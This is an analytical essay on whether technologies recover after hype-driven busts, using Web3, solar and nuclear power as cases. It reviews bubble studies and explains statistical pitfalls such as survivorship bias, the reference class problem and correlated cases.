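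Much of the excitement was about non-fungible tokens (NFTs), which record who owns a particular item, such as a digital picture. Monthly NFT trading fell from about $17 billion in January 2022 to under $500 million that September, according to the data firm Dune Analytics. That 97% drop matches the famous figure for video games, and it is also exaggerated. The peak was inflated because some trading sites paid rewards for activity, and people bought tokens from themselves to collect the rewards, but the fall was still huge. Venture investment in blockchain companies also dropped, from more than $30 billion in 2022 to about $10 billion in 2023.

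Few people seem to have used the services that Web3 promised, though counts differ widely. In October 2022 the analytics firm DappRadar reported that Decentraland, a virtual world whose tokens were worth more than $1 billion, had 38 active users in a day. DappRadar counted only people who made a blockchain transaction, and Decentraland said that about 8,000 people visited each day. Even 8,000 would be small for an ordinary online game.

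Prices recovered much more than use did. Ether, the currency of the blockchain on which much of Web3 ran, lost about 80% of its value between November 2021 and June 2022, then reached a new record in August 2025. By that autumn, people also held more than $300 billion of stablecoins, well above the 2022 peak. Stablecoins are tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. They are useful for trading other cryptocurrencies and sending money abroad, so there is clearly some demand for blockchains.

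Whether that counts as a recovery depends on what the technology is called, as it did with WAP and the mobile internet. "Blockchain finance" had come back by 2025, but "Web3", as a plan to replace the big online platforms, had not. Ether reached a record price without Web3 coming back, whereas internet use kept growing for years after 2000 before share prices recovered. Web3 could still succeed, since only a few years have passed, but ether's record is not much evidence that it will.

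### Solar power

Solar shares crashed in 2008, although The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* claims that solar power spread without a bust.

The first column of figures in the table tracks the main American fund of solar companies, which opened in April 2008. The last column is the product of the two before it. All the figures are approximate, particularly the panel prices, because analysts' estimates for the same year can differ by 20% or more.

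| Year | Solar shares at year-end (2008 peak = 100) | Panel price per watt | Installed that year, worldwide | Implied panel sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 30 | $4.00 | 7 GW | $28 billion |
| 2009 | 35 | $2.50 | 8 GW | $20 billion |
| 2010 | 25 | $1.90 | 17 GW | $32 billion |
| 2011 | 8 | $1.50 | 30 GW | $45 billion |
| 2012 | 5 | $0.80 | 30 GW | $24 billion |
| 2013 | 12 | $0.75 | 38 GW | $29 billion |

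Solar shares lost about 95% of their value in four and a half years, compared with 78% for the Nasdaq after 2000. The financial crisis caused much of the fall in 2008, when nearly all shares dropped, but it can't explain the losses of 2011 and 2012. Many manufacturers failed in those years. The American company Solyndra went bankrupt in 2011 after receiving a $535 million federal loan guarantee. Q-Cells of Germany, once the world's largest maker of solar cells, went bankrupt in 2012. The main subsidiary of China's Suntech, which had recently been the largest maker of panels, went bankrupt in 2013.

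Meanwhile, annual solar installations more than quadrupled. Chinese companies had built many factories and the silicon used in panels had become much cheaper, so by 2012 panels sold for about a fifth of their 2008 price. This ruined many manufacturers but attracted customers who could not have afforded panels before. The surplus resembled the glut of video game cartridges in 1983, except that the cost of making panels was also falling quickly, so prices stayed low after the surplus had gone.

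The table supports three different histories of solar power:

- By installations, it was a smooth success, with at most a pause in 2012. American output from large solar plants has risen every year since 2006 and grew 34% in 2025, according to OK Energy Today's *Wind/solar generated 17% of US electricity in 2025* (2026).
- By panel sales, it was a crash and a recovery. Sales fell by nearly half in 2012, and on similarly rough figures they did not pass their 2011 level until the early 2020s.
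- By share prices, it was a crash without a recovery. At its next peak, in early 2021, the fund was worth only about 40% of what it had been in 2008, and it then lost more than half of that.

The Economist may have judged solar power by installations, which would be reasonable. But in the same article it counts the internet as having completed the hype cycle, because the stock market crashed and many companies failed, even though internet use never fell. By that standard, solar power also had a bust and belongs among the recoveries. Moving it there would slightly raise the share of technologies that recovered.

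American nuclear reactors generated about twice as much electricity in 2025 as all the country's solar panels, including those on roofs, even though nuclear is usually considered the disappointment and solar the success. Solar should have more than double nuclear's capacity by the end of 2026, according to a projection in North American Clean Energy's *Renewables Were 26% of U.S. Electrical Generation and 36% of Installed Capacity* (2026), but panels produce nothing at night. People seem to judge the two much more by whether they are growing and by what was promised than by how much electricity they supply.

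### What an observer could have seen during the bust

These outcomes would be more useful to a forecaster if something had distinguished the cases beforehand. In *What's Behind Technological Hype?* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2019), the technology consultant Jeffrey Funk suggested asking whether customers are already using a hyped technology and whether its suppliers are financially sound. He also suggested asking how much better it is than what it would replace, given what each costs, and whether its cost and performance are improving.

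The questions are sensible, but Funk's own use of them shows how hard they are to apply. He was sceptical of solar power and electric cars and argued that their supporters ignored the economics, while the costs of both were falling fast. Asking his question about suppliers would also have led to the wrong answer for solar in 2012, when many of the biggest manufacturers were close to bankruptcy.

The table compares the four cases on some features that were at least partly visible during each bust.

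| | Unit cost | Use during the bust | Main alternative | Government's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Rising | Growing, but new orders stopped | Coal, later gas | Loans and research money, but stricter safety rules |
| Home 3D printing | Falling | Growing from a very low level | Mass-produced goods | Small |
| Web3 | Falling | Low, and falling for NFTs | Ordinary websites | Uncertain rules |
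| Solar power | Falling fast | Growing, with new orders | Coal and gas | Large subsidies |

The trend in unit costs is the clearest difference between solar and nuclear power in the table. Reactors started in 1976 and 1977 cost 3.4 times as much per kilowatt, after inflation, as those started ten years earlier, while panels became about 80% cheaper in four years. The size of the product may explain the difference. A factory makes thousands of panels a day and can improve the next batch. Reactors under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident took an average of 12 years to finish, so each generation of engineers had very few chances to improve the design.

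Low cost was not enough for Web3, though. The average transaction fee on its main blockchain was above $50 at times in 2021, and newer systems have since cut it to a few cents, but customers did not leave the big platforms. A low price is also not always a reliable sign, because prices can fall below cost during a glut. It is more reliable if it lasts after the weakest companies have closed.

People kept using both nuclear and solar power, so continued use can't explain why nuclear stopped growing. Continued use is probably a better sign of whether a technology will last than of whether it will expand. New orders were a better sign of growth. Americans used more nuclear electricity every year until 1978, but by then utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors, whereas solar developers were still buying panels in record or near-record amounts in 2012.

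A good substitute may be the greatest threat to a technology in a bust. Nuclear power competed with coal and gas, 3D printers with shops, and Web3 with websites that were faster and free to join. But solar power also competed with coal and gas, and it grew even as American gas became very cheap.

That was partly because Germany and other countries guaranteed high prices for solar electricity, which kept people buying panels while manufacturers went bankrupt. Governments had also given nuclear power plenty of help, including a legal limit on the industry's liability for accidents. Safety rules then raised its costs, but orders had collapsed before the strictest ones took effect. Regulation probably mattered in both cases, but forecasters could not have made much use of it without predicting elections and accidents.

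These hypotheses come from four cases, and it is easy to find an explanation that fits so few. The British railways count against the hypothesis about costs, because they also went far over budget and lasted anyway. Rising costs may prevent a recovery only when customers have a good alternative. A Victorian traveller had little besides a stagecoach or a canal boat, while an American utility in 1975 could build a coal plant. This explanation is plausible, but it has been adjusted to fit one more known outcome. To test it, someone would have to rate technologies on cost and substitutes during their busts, publish the ratings and wait at least ten years.

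## What studies of many booms find

Several teams have looked for patterns in much larger samples of booms. They differ in what they count as a boom, how long they wait for a crash, and whether their samples could include failed technologies. Nearly all of them measure share prices, because the records are good. Readers can learn a fair amount from this work about the odds and depth of a crash, but much less about whether a technology will last.

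### Industries whose shares doubled

The economist Eugene Fama defines a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". He doubts that such bubbles exist, and says nobody has found a statistical way to identify one. Greenwood, Shleifer and You tested this in *Bubbles for Fama* (2017, final version published in 2019) by checking what happened each time an American industry's share prices rose sharply.

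"Bubbles for Fama" sorted American shares into 48 industries and looked for any industry of at least ten firms that had returned 100% or more in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. To exclude industries that were only recovering from a slump, it also required a gain of at least 50% over five years. It defined a crash as a fall of 40% or more within the next two years.

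They found 40 such run-ups between 1928 and 2012, of which 21 crashed. They then repeated the exercise abroad and found 107 run-ups in 31 countries, of which 53 crashed. The table shows how the crash rate changes with the size of the run-up. An industry's return had to pass each threshold both before and after subtracting the market's return.

| Gain over two years | Crashed within two years, US | Crashed within two years, other countries |
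|---|---|---|
| Any industry at any time | 14% | 24% |
| At least 50% | 20% | 36% |
| At least 100% | 53% | 50% |
| At least 150% | 80% | 67% |

In the United States, a crash was little more likely than usual after a 50% gain, but nearly four times as likely as usual after a doubling. The 80% figure comes from only 15 run-ups, so it would be very different if two or three of them had turned out another way.

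Fama was still right about average returns. Over the next two years, the 21 American industries that crashed lost an average of 42%, and the 19 others gained an average of 46%. Together they returned about zero, as did the whole market. Even in the cases that crashed, prices rose another 30% on average before they peaked. German technology shares passed the threshold in March 1998, so anyone who bet against them then had to wait 23 months for the peak.

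Some features of a run-up helped to separate the crashes from the rest. In run-ups that ended in a crash, prices tended to have risen faster in the most recent year, the shares had become more volatile, more companies had issued new shares, young companies had outperformed older ones, and the stock market as a whole was expensive. Trading volume did not help, because it was high in all the American run-ups.

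Sales growth didn't help either, for the same reason. The industries that crashed also had real and rapidly growing sales, which people often cite to defend a boom. In the foreign sample, the run-ups with faster sales growth had lower returns afterwards.

The American sample contains fewer than 40 separate events, because some of the 40 run-ups belonged to the same boom. Four were parts of the dot-com boom (software, hardware, electronic equipment and measuring equipment), and at least four more belonged to the boom of 1929. Greenwood and colleagues adjusted their statistics for this, but it is hard to know how many separate events the sample contains. Many of the industries were also not new technologies. Coal in the 2000s and precious metals in the 1970s, for example, boomed because commodity prices rose. The study is the most careful of those discussed here and has the clearest definitions,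 but it covers share booms of every kind.

### How often new technologies have had bubbles

In *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (2018), the marketing and finance researchers Alina Sorescu, Sorin Sorescu and two colleagues examined 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000, looking for bubbles in the shares of the companies that brought them to market. *The AI Boom Is Bound to Bust*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that a study of the same size found 37 bubbles, or 73%, and adds that most bubbles have not been calamitous.

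The Sorescus and their colleagues found larger bubbles for innovations that were more radical, more visible to the public at launch, or more useful when other companies make products for them, as with a games console. Companies tended to sell new shares during the bubble, and they raised more money when the bubble was bigger. This is some of the best statistical support for the idea of productive bubbles, because speculators' money was going to the companies developing the technology. But Greenwood and colleagues found that heavy share issuance was a sign of a coming crash. The two findings are compatible because a company that sells overpriced shares raises money cheaply at its new shareholders' expense.

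All 51 innovations in the sample were major ones, so the 73% is the chance that a major innovation had a bubble. Someone in the middle of a boom usually wants to know the reverse, the chance that a technology with a bubble is major. That depends on how many technologies that weren't major also had bubbles, which can't be learned from this sample. If 20 did over the same two centuries, then 37 of 57 bubbles, or 65%, involved major innovations. If 100 did, the share is 27%.

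Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch, who had earlier helped to count the surviving dot-coms, asked why some technologies have bubbles and others do not. Their book *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019) is built around 58 technologies, and with later additions the total is 88. They deliberately included technologies without bubbles, which most histories of speculation ignore. They link bubbles to four conditions:

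- Nobody knows how the technology will make money, or for whom.
- Investors can buy "pure plays", companies whose fortunes depend almost entirely on the technology.
- Many inexperienced people are investing.
- The technology makes a good story, which leads many people to expect the same future at the same time.

Radio in the 1920s met all four. Listeners could tune in free, so it was unclear who would pay for the programmes. The Radio Corporation of America was close to a pure play, a wave of new investors had entered the market, and the technology was exciting and easy to understand. RCA's shares lost more than 95% of their value between 1929 and 1932. Radio itself became almost universal, funded mainly by advertising, as the web later was.

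Nylon was new and famous, but DuPont, which owned it, was a large chemical company with many other products, so investors who were wildly optimistic about nylon had no good way to bet on it alone. The lack of pure plays, companies focused on a single technology, may also help explain why plastics, which Perez compares to AI, have no bubble in her table.

The conditions are plausible, though two of them are hard to rate fairly in hindsight. A technology that drew a crowd of speculators will later seem to have had a compelling story. Researchers could avoid this bias by having people rate the stories from old newspapers without knowing how the shares did. The conditions also explain only why shares boom and crash, not whether the technology lasts. Radio and nylon both lasted, though only radio had a bubble.

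### Three centuries of buildouts

William Gildea's *Borrowed Time*, published in November 2026, has by far the largest sample. As Warren and Gildea summarise it, he studied nearly 800 technologies over three centuries and found some 200 booms that needed a physical buildout. Three in four of those booms ended in a bust, with share prices falling a median of 58% within three years of their peak.

The three-in-four figure covers only the booms that needed a buildout. About 150 busts would be 75% of those booms but only 19% of all 800 technologies, so heavy construction seems to add a lot to the risk of a bust. It is impossible to tell how much without the bust rate for booms that needed no buildout.

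Warren and Gildea also describe what past busts had in common. Investors could buy shares in companies that worked only on the new technology, which Goldfarb and Kirsch call pure plays. Outsiders had provided the money, much of it as debt, and companies had built before paying customers arrived. The two pairs of researchers used different samples and both identified pure plays as a condition, which is encouraging, although the samples probably share many famous cases.

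Their summary does not define a boom or a bust, and the results could depend heavily on both definitions. If Gildea counted a boom as a bust only after a large fall in share prices, the typical fall would have to be large. In Greenwood and colleagues' study, the foreign run-ups that crashed fell an average of 65% from peak to low within the two years, but a run-up had to fall at least 40% to be in that group. The average worst fall was 22% for the run-ups that didn't crash and about 43% for all 107, so expecting a 65% fall after every run-up means assuming that every one will crash.

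The studies measure different things, so they can't be combined to say that about three-quarters of technology booms end in a bust. The 73% figure is the share of major innovations that had a bubble, while Gildea's three in four is the share of buildout booms that went bust. Their similarity is probably a coincidence. Greenwood and colleagues' figure of 53% is lower partly because they stopped counting after two years.

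That deadline matters because a crash is much more likely over a longer period. An ordinary American industry has a 14% chance of crashing in any two years. If two-year periods were independent, its chance over ten years would be 1 − 0.86⁵, or 53%. Crashes tend to cluster, so the true figure may be somewhat lower. Still, a forecaster who predicts a 40% fall without a deadline has about an even chance of being right within a decade about an industry chosen at random.

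### Deutsche Bank's warning signals

Deutsche Bank's analysts studied 19 general-purpose technologies, including railways, electricity and semiconductors, over more than 200 years to look for signs that a crash was getting closer. They chose five signals that trading in a technology's shares may have peaked. *AI股大幅回撤逼近？* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 中金在线, lists the signals and reports which ones AI had met by the start of December 2026.

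| Signal | Met by AI? |
|---|---|
| The technology's leading shares doubled in two years | Yes |
| They also rose at least 50% more than the rest of the market | Yes |
| The market's price was more than 1.5 times its 20-year average, relative to long-run earnings | Yes |
| Over two years, an index of the leading shares weighted by company size beat an equally weighted one by 25% | No |
| The number of leading shares doubled in three years | No |

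In past technology cycles with three signals, the median fall from peak to trough was 67%. Shares that fall 67% have to triple to get back to their peak.

*Achtung* (Werther, 2026), an article for a German investors' magazine, lists growing concentration as a warning sign. The Chinese list fits the bank's other figures better. AI companies made up about 30% of the value of America's 100 largest listed companies, down from 37% in 2025. Only railways had ever been more dominant, at nearly 80%, in a much less diverse economy. According to both articles, the analysts did not expect an immediate crash. Past shakeouts usually needed an outside shock, such as a recession or a shortage of credit, and the analysts thought neither was likely soon.

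Greenwood and colleagues' results suggest some caution about the first two signals. Shares that have doubled and beaten the market by 50 points pass their 50% threshold, but not necessarily their 100% threshold. Among American industries, 20% of those that passed the 50% threshold then crashed, compared with 53% of those that passed the 100% threshold. The signal about an expensive market has better independent support, since a similar measure helped to distinguish the crashes from the other run-ups in both of their samples.

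The 67% figure needs more caution because it is based on at most 19 cycles, and probably far fewer, since many would not have had three signals. The analysts also seem to have chosen their signals after seeing how all 19 technologies turned out. Signals chosen this way nearly always work better on the old cases than on new ones.

The bank claims that share prices and technologies develop at different speeds. Some older technologies took years to do much for either productivity or investors. Shares in information technologies made most of their gains early. In the first five years after launch, they typically beat the market by a median of 10% to 28% a year. Their lead peaked after about 5.4 years, and half of it had gone by the tenth year.

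According to 中财网's *200年股市研究警示：AI投资黄金期2027或结束* (2026), AI's lead would peak around the spring of 2028, counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The article bases this estimate on seven technologies. The median of seven numbers is the fourth in order, so one or two different cases could move the date by years.

The choice of starting point could move the predicted peak even more. Netscape released its web browser in December 1994, and the Nasdaq peaked a little over five years later, which fits the pattern. But the internet is much older than Netscape. If AI's start is instead set at the image-recognition contest of 2012, which is equally reasonable, AI shares should have peaked relative to the market in early 2018. The general claim that investors price in a technology's future long before it arrives is much more reliable than the predicted date.

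The analysts saw no historical reason to think that a mature share rally means a technology will fail to transform the economy. They may be right, but all 19 technologies in their sample had already succeeded, so they could hardly have found such a reason there.

### A boom and bust without a mistake

Most of this work treats a crash as the correction of an error. In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009), however, the financial economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi used a model to show that a technology's shares could boom and then fall as a side effect of the technology's success, even if investors made the best possible use of what they knew.

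When a new technology appears, nobody knows how productive it will be, and companies try it on a small scale. If it fails, hardly anyone's income suffers, and an investor who owns many different shares loses little. Economists call this a diversifiable risk, and investors ask for little extra return for bearing it. If the trials go well, people expect higher profits and the companies' share prices rise.

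If the results are good enough to justify the cost of switching, the whole economy adopts the technology. People still don't know exactly how productive it will be, but now everyone's income depends on it. The shares will pay badly if everyone is poor, which is when an extra dollar would be worth most. Nobody can diversify that risk away, so investors demand a higher return and discount future profits more heavily, which lowers the share price.

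The price of a share is E[*m* × *D*], where E is the expected value, *D* is the share's payout, and *m* is the value of an extra dollar in each possible outcome. Suppose a share will pay $3 if the technology turns out to be very productive and $1 if it does not, with even odds. The average income is $100, and a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich.

Before adoption, income will be $100 either way, so *m* is 1 and the share is worth the average payout, $2. Now suppose the economy adopts the technology, which will raise income to $150 if it is very productive and, because switching is expensive, cut it to $75 if it is not. Then *m* is 100/150 = 0.67 in the good case and 100/75 = 1.33 in the bad one. The price is ½ × 3 × 0.67 + ½ × 1 × 1.33 = $1.67. The share has lost 17% of its value, although its possible payouts and their odds are exactly the same. (A guaranteed dollar is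 still worth one dollar, so the whole fall is due to risk.)

The table adds the earlier boom to this invented example.

| Stage | Chance that it is very productive | Chance of adoption | Share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials begin | 25% | Remote | $1.50 |
| Trials go well | 50% | Remote | $2.00 |
| Adoption looks possible | 50% | 50% | $1.83 |
| Adoption is certain | 50% | 100% | $1.67 |

In the model, good news raises both expected profits and the chance of adoption, which increases risk. The effect on profits is stronger at first, but the effect on risk later outweighs it. This pattern is strongest when a technology is very uncertain and spreads quickly.

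An investor could not have profited from knowing this theory. When the trials began, they were equally likely to go well or badly. Good results raised the share price to $2, but bad results would have ruled out the technology being very productive and lowered the price to $1. The average of those two prices is $1.50, which is what the share already cost. Investors also could not have counted on the later fall, because the price would have stayed at $2 if adoption had remained unlikely.

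Historians miss the technologies whose trials go badly, because the share price slips, companies lose interest and nobody writes about a bubble. When the trials go well, a technological revolution follows, and its shares boom and then crash. Someone who studies only technological revolutions, as Perez did, will therefore tend to find a crash in each one, even if investors never made a mistake. The pattern is real in those cases, but an observer can't use it to make predictions without already knowing which technologies will become revolutions.

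Pástor and Veronesi found support for the model in data on American railroads from 1830 to 1861 and on the internet from 1992 to 2005. But it probably explains only part of those busts. The 17% fall in the example is much smaller than the Nasdaq's 78%, and a change in risk can cause a fall that large only under generous assumptions. If investors expect profits to grow 6% a year forever, raising their discount rate from 7% to 10.5% cuts the price from 100 times this year's profit to 22 times, a fall of 78%. However, no company's profits can outgrow the economy forever. Telecom investors in the late 1990s also received false figures for internet traffic, and the model doesn't account for that kind of error.

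Greenwood and colleagues found that public facts, such as a rush of new share issues, helped identify which run-ups would earn poor returns. This counts against the model as a general account, because such facts would not help if prices always reflected the best available information. They also warn that a trading rule based on these facts would benefit from hindsight, because investors at the time did not know which facts would matter. They accept that a higher chance of a crash does not by itself prove investors irrational, since people may reasonably raise their valuations on good news until something disappoints them.

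If the model explains busts even in part, a fall in a technology's shares could mean either that investors think less of the technology or that they now expect the whole economy to depend on it. In the second case, the shares should move more closely with the rest of the market, and use of the technology should keep growing. But shares also move more closely with the market in an ordinary recession, when most of them fall together.

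### How little of this concerns durability

None of the studies above reports whether people were still using each technology decades after its bust. The table summarises what they offer instead.

| Study | Cases | Will there be a crash? | How deep? | Will the technology last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenwood and colleagues | 40 US and 107 foreign industry run-ups | About half fell at least 40% within two years | Average of 65% in foreign crashes | Not measured |
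| Sorescu and colleagues | 51 major innovations | 73% had a bubble | No estimate used here | Success assumed by the choice of cases |
| Goldfarb and Kirsch | 58 technologies, later 88 | More likely under four conditions | No estimate used here | Not their question |
| Gildea | About 200 buildout booms | Three in four ended in a bust | Median of 58% within three years | No rate in the summary |
| Deutsche Bank | 19 general-purpose technologies | More likely with more signals | Median of 67% with three signals | Success assumed by the choice of cases |
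| Pástor and Veronesi | A model, compared with railroads and the internet | Can't be predicted | Depends on uncertainty and speed of adoption | Success is part of the pattern |

The Economist roughly estimated from Gartner's charts that six in ten technologies in the trough do not rise again. This is still the closest thing to a count of how many technologies last, though it concerns expectations more than share prices.

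The two busts that Warren and Gildea name had different outcomes. American nuclear power stopped expanding, but people all over the world still ride bicycles despite the bust in British bicycle making in the 1890s. The economic historian William Quinn found that cycle companies' shares more than tripled in early 1896 and had lost about 70% of their value by the end of 1898. Gildea's list would be a good place to start a better count. Somebody could look up the use of each technology 30 years after its bust, leaving out those too recent to judge. With about 150 independent cases, the base rate would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, which is far better than anything now available.

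## Why a sequence of boom, bust and return is weak evidence

Railways, video games, the internet and AI all boomed, crashed and came back, but these cases are much weaker evidence than they seem that other technologies will do the same. People tend to argue from them because nobody has a good count of which technologies lasted, and a technology that has just crashed seems to be partway through the same sequence. *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, for example, quotes Noah Smith as expecting AI to be "like every other technology", with an expensive buildout, a huge bust and a slow revival.

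### Choosing cases by how they ended

Someone who has read only about technologies that recovered can't judge how often technologies recover, because the failures are missing from their evidence. This is survivorship bias, a common form of selection on the outcome. *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?* (2025) illustrates it with a story about shipwrecked sailors. Those who got home used to say that dolphins had saved them by nudging them towards land. Biologists later found that dolphins nudge swimmers in every direction, but the sailors who were pushed out to sea did not survive to report it.

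*How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) shows how studying only successful cases can mislead researchers. Many scholars had concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow, because Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico grew fast while their governments kept workers' organisations weak. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on repression and compared the scores with their growth between 1960 and 1982. Among East Asian countries, repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. In a much larger sample that included slow-growing countries, it accounted for only 7%, and the relationship was slightly negative. Governments in slow-growing countries repressed labour just as often. Crashes could likewise be as common among technologies that failed as among those that succeeded.

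The East Asian result shows how a researcher could select successes without meaning to. Growth in the region was unusually high, so choosing it had much the same effect as choosing fast-growing countries. Words such as "transformative" cause the same problem in histories of technology. Haver Analytics observes that "truly transformative technologies almost always arrive alongside periods of financial excess", and names railroads, electricity, telecoms and the internet. That may well be true, but people call a technology transformative after it has transformed something, so the observation can't help an investor who doesn't yet know whether a new technology will be transformative.

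### Which past cases to compare

Suppose an insurer wants to know the chance that a 50-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis will live to 61. Survival rates differ for 50-year-olds, Englishmen and people with tuberculosis, and the man belongs to all three groups. The logician John Venn used an example like this in the nineteenth century, and philosophers now call the problem of choosing which group to use the reference class problem.

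The philosopher Alan Hájek (2007) argues in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* that the reference class problem affects every theory of probability informative enough to guide decisions, not just those that define probability as frequency. He suggests treating all probabilities as conditional, so "the chance that he reaches 61" is incomplete until someone adds "given that he is fifty" or "given that he has tuberculosis". Hájek concedes that the insurer still wouldn't know which of these probabilities to use.

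Researchers on bubbles have reached opposite conclusions partly because they measure different outcomes. The investor Jeremy Grantham (2026), in *Valuing AI*, defines a bubble as a price two standard deviations above its long-term trend, after inflation. His firm studied more than 300 of these across many kinds of asset and found that all but a few, such as oil after 1970, returned to trend. Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler (2026), in *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024*, measured how often a crash wiped out the gains from a boom in American shares. They concluded that bubbles are "extremely rare" and that booms do not reliably predict crashes, though they do predict bigger swings in both directions. Both results could be correct, since a price can return to its trend without losing everything it gained in the boom.

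Narrowing the reference class makes the cases more similar but leaves fewer of them. Kedrosky (2026) says in *Framing the AI Moment, and What We Got Wrong* that most Western bubbles have been driven by one or more of government, technology, real estate and credit. He thinks AI's boom involves all four, which makes it "perhaps only comparable to the railroads". If he is right, the best-matched class has about one member, too few for a useful base rate. Even with ten independent cases, an estimated base rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 31 percentage points either way.

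Forecasters can reasonably choose a reference class by the features most likely to affect the outcome, such as how long the equipment lasts. But sensible people will disagree about which features those are. A forecaster who gets a probability of 35% from one plausible class and 60% from another should report both figures, because the gap is part of the uncertainty.

### What counts as coming back

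Both optimists and pessimists cite the American railroad crash of 1873. Smith uses it to show that a technology can be fine after a financial disaster. The historian Liaquat Ahamed, writing in Fortune (2026), uses it as a warning about spending on AI infrastructure, which he says could reach 2% to 3% of GDP a year. "I have seen numbers like these before," he writes. "They did not end well." They do not disagree about what happened, but Smith is mostly talking about the railroads and Ahamed about the economy around them.

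Someone who chooses how to measure recovery after seeing the results will usually find a measure that recovered. Suppose share prices, revenue, investment and use each have a 40% chance of regaining their peak, independently of one another. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%. In reality the four tend to move together, so the chance would be lower, but still well above 40%.

Choosing a broader name helps in the same way, as it did for AI after expert systems failed. A recent example comes from *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), a study of 914 AI companies by the WeChat publication 动察Beating, reprinted by the Chinese business site Huxiu. Funding for office-automation software fell 86% in two years, and funding for computer vision fell 67%. But private investment in AI as a whole was never down by half for long, because investors moved their money to other kinds of AI, so the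 bust in computer vision hardly appears in the figures for AI.

Given enough time, an industry can also become "bigger than ever" just by growing with the economy. If an industry's sales fall by half and then grow at the same rate as the economy, say 5% a year before adjusting for inflation, they will return to their peak in about 14 years, but the industry's share of the economy will still be half what it was before the crash.

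### Stories that have not ended

In the early 1960s the economist Albert Hirschman argued that countries eventually bring inflation under control, as competing groups learn that their struggle over incomes is futile. His study of Chile ended in 1961. Inflation there had fallen from 33% in 1958 and 1959 to 5% in 1960 and 10% in 1961, which fitted his argument. But inflation rose again, and Chile had hyperinflation from 1973 to 1976. Geddes thinks Hirschman would probably have reached a different conclusion if he had waited a few years.

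Share prices can mislead in the same way. The Irrelevant Investor, a finance blog, describes American health-care shares that more than doubled between April 1976 and April 1978, then rose by an average of more than 65% a year for three years before a serious fall in 1981. A study that looked for a crash within two years of April 1978 would find none, but one that looked within four years might find one. By the time of the fall, though, the shares had more than quadrupled since April 1978, so they would have had to lose over three-quarters of their value to return to their price at that date.

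The recovery rate after a bust depends on how we count technologies whose outcome is still undecided. There are often many of these, because a recovery has a date but a failure may only show as a continued lack of recovery. Suppose that out of 100 busted technologies, 40 have recovered, 15 are plainly dead and 45 are undecided. The recovery rate is 73% (40 ÷ 55) if we leave out the undecided ones and 40% if we count them as failures. It is better to judge every technology at the same point, say 15 years after its low, and to leave out those that haven't reached it.

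The wait for a promised technology can be very long. In the study on Huxiu, 动察Beating also collected 239 public promises about AI that had a target year. Only about a tenth had come true on time, and the unkept ones had already taken a median of 3.7 times as long as planned.

### Peaks and troughs look obvious only afterwards

The Nasdaq index peaked in March 2000 and had fallen to about 3,200 by late May. It then rose by about a third, to more than 4,200 in July, which could easily have been mistaken for the start of the recovery. The index later fell to about 65% below its May low. Charts of the dot-com bust now show one peak and one trough, with the summer rise as a brief interruption in the fall between them.

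Every series of prices rises from its lowest point, unless that point is also the latest. "Prices recovered after the trough" is therefore true almost by definition, and it doesn't help someone who doesn't know whether the trough has come.

The economist Dario Perkins says in a January 2026 Fortune article that bubbles are harder to identify at the time because people disagree about how much companies should be worth, and the measures investors rely on can change. *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that common statistical tests find bubbles too often when a general-purpose technology is spreading, because real improvements in expected profits can also make prices accelerate. After adjusting for this, the paper finds that the dot-com bubble was concentrated in the four months from December 1999 to March 2000, though many histories start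 it years earlier.

### Cases that share a cause

Some of the best-known recoveries are related, so together they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent cases would be. Dot-coms and telecom companies fell in the same bust, and both benefited from the later growth of the internet. Better and cheaper chips helped video games, the internet and AI to recover. Cases can also affect one another, as when profits from Britain's railway boom of the 1830s encouraged the much worse investments of the 1840s.

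If *n* cases have an average correlation of *r*, they contain about as much information as *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent cases. If the correlation were 0.3, for example, five famous recoveries would be equivalent to about 2.3 independent cases. Adding more similar cases would help very little, because even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about 3.3.

Greenwood and colleagues acknowledge that their 40 American run-ups give "limited power", meaning that the sample is too small to detect many real effects. They repeated the test abroad but called it "not fully independent". A boom in American technology shares is likely to appear in German and Japanese ones too.

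### How much a trough should change a forecast

To find out whether a trough is a good or bad sign, a researcher needs to know how often troughs occurred among both successes and failures. Geddes did such a count for Theda Skocpol's theory of revolutions. Skocpol had studied France, Russia and China and argued that foreign military threats set off revolutions in countries with certain social structures. Geddes looked at nine Latin American countries with similar structures. Eight times, one of these countries lost a war and was invaded or lost territory, and a revolution followed within 20 years only once. Two other revolutions happened without such a defeat. Geddes did not choose the countries at random and admits that her measure of threat is crude, but her count raises doubts about the theory that Skocpol's three cases could not have raised.

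The Economist's two estimates from Gartner's charts allow a rough count. A fifth of technologies completed the whole cycle, and four in ten of those in the trough rose again, so half must have entered the trough (0.2 ÷ 0.4). That is 50 out of every 100, of which 20 recovered and 30 did not. The Economist gives no split for the other 50. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 of them succeeded without a trough and 20 faded quietly.

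| | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Entered the trough | 20 | 30 |
| No trough | 30 (assumed) | 20 (assumed) |

The probability of a trough was then 20 ÷ 50, or 0.4, among the successes and 30 ÷ 50, or 0.6, among the failures. The likelihood ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or two-thirds. A forecaster multiplies the odds of success by this ratio. Odds of 1 to 1 become 2 to 3, so on these figures a trough modestly lowers the chance of success, from 50% to 40%.

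The assumption about the other 50 technologies matters a great deal, as the next table shows.

| Succeeded without a trough | Chance of success before learning of a trough | Likelihood ratio | Chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 50 | 30% | 1.56 | 40% |
| 20 of 50 | 40% | 1.00 | 40% |
| 30 of 50 | 50% | 0.67 | 40% |
| 40 of 50 | 60% | 0.44 | 40% |

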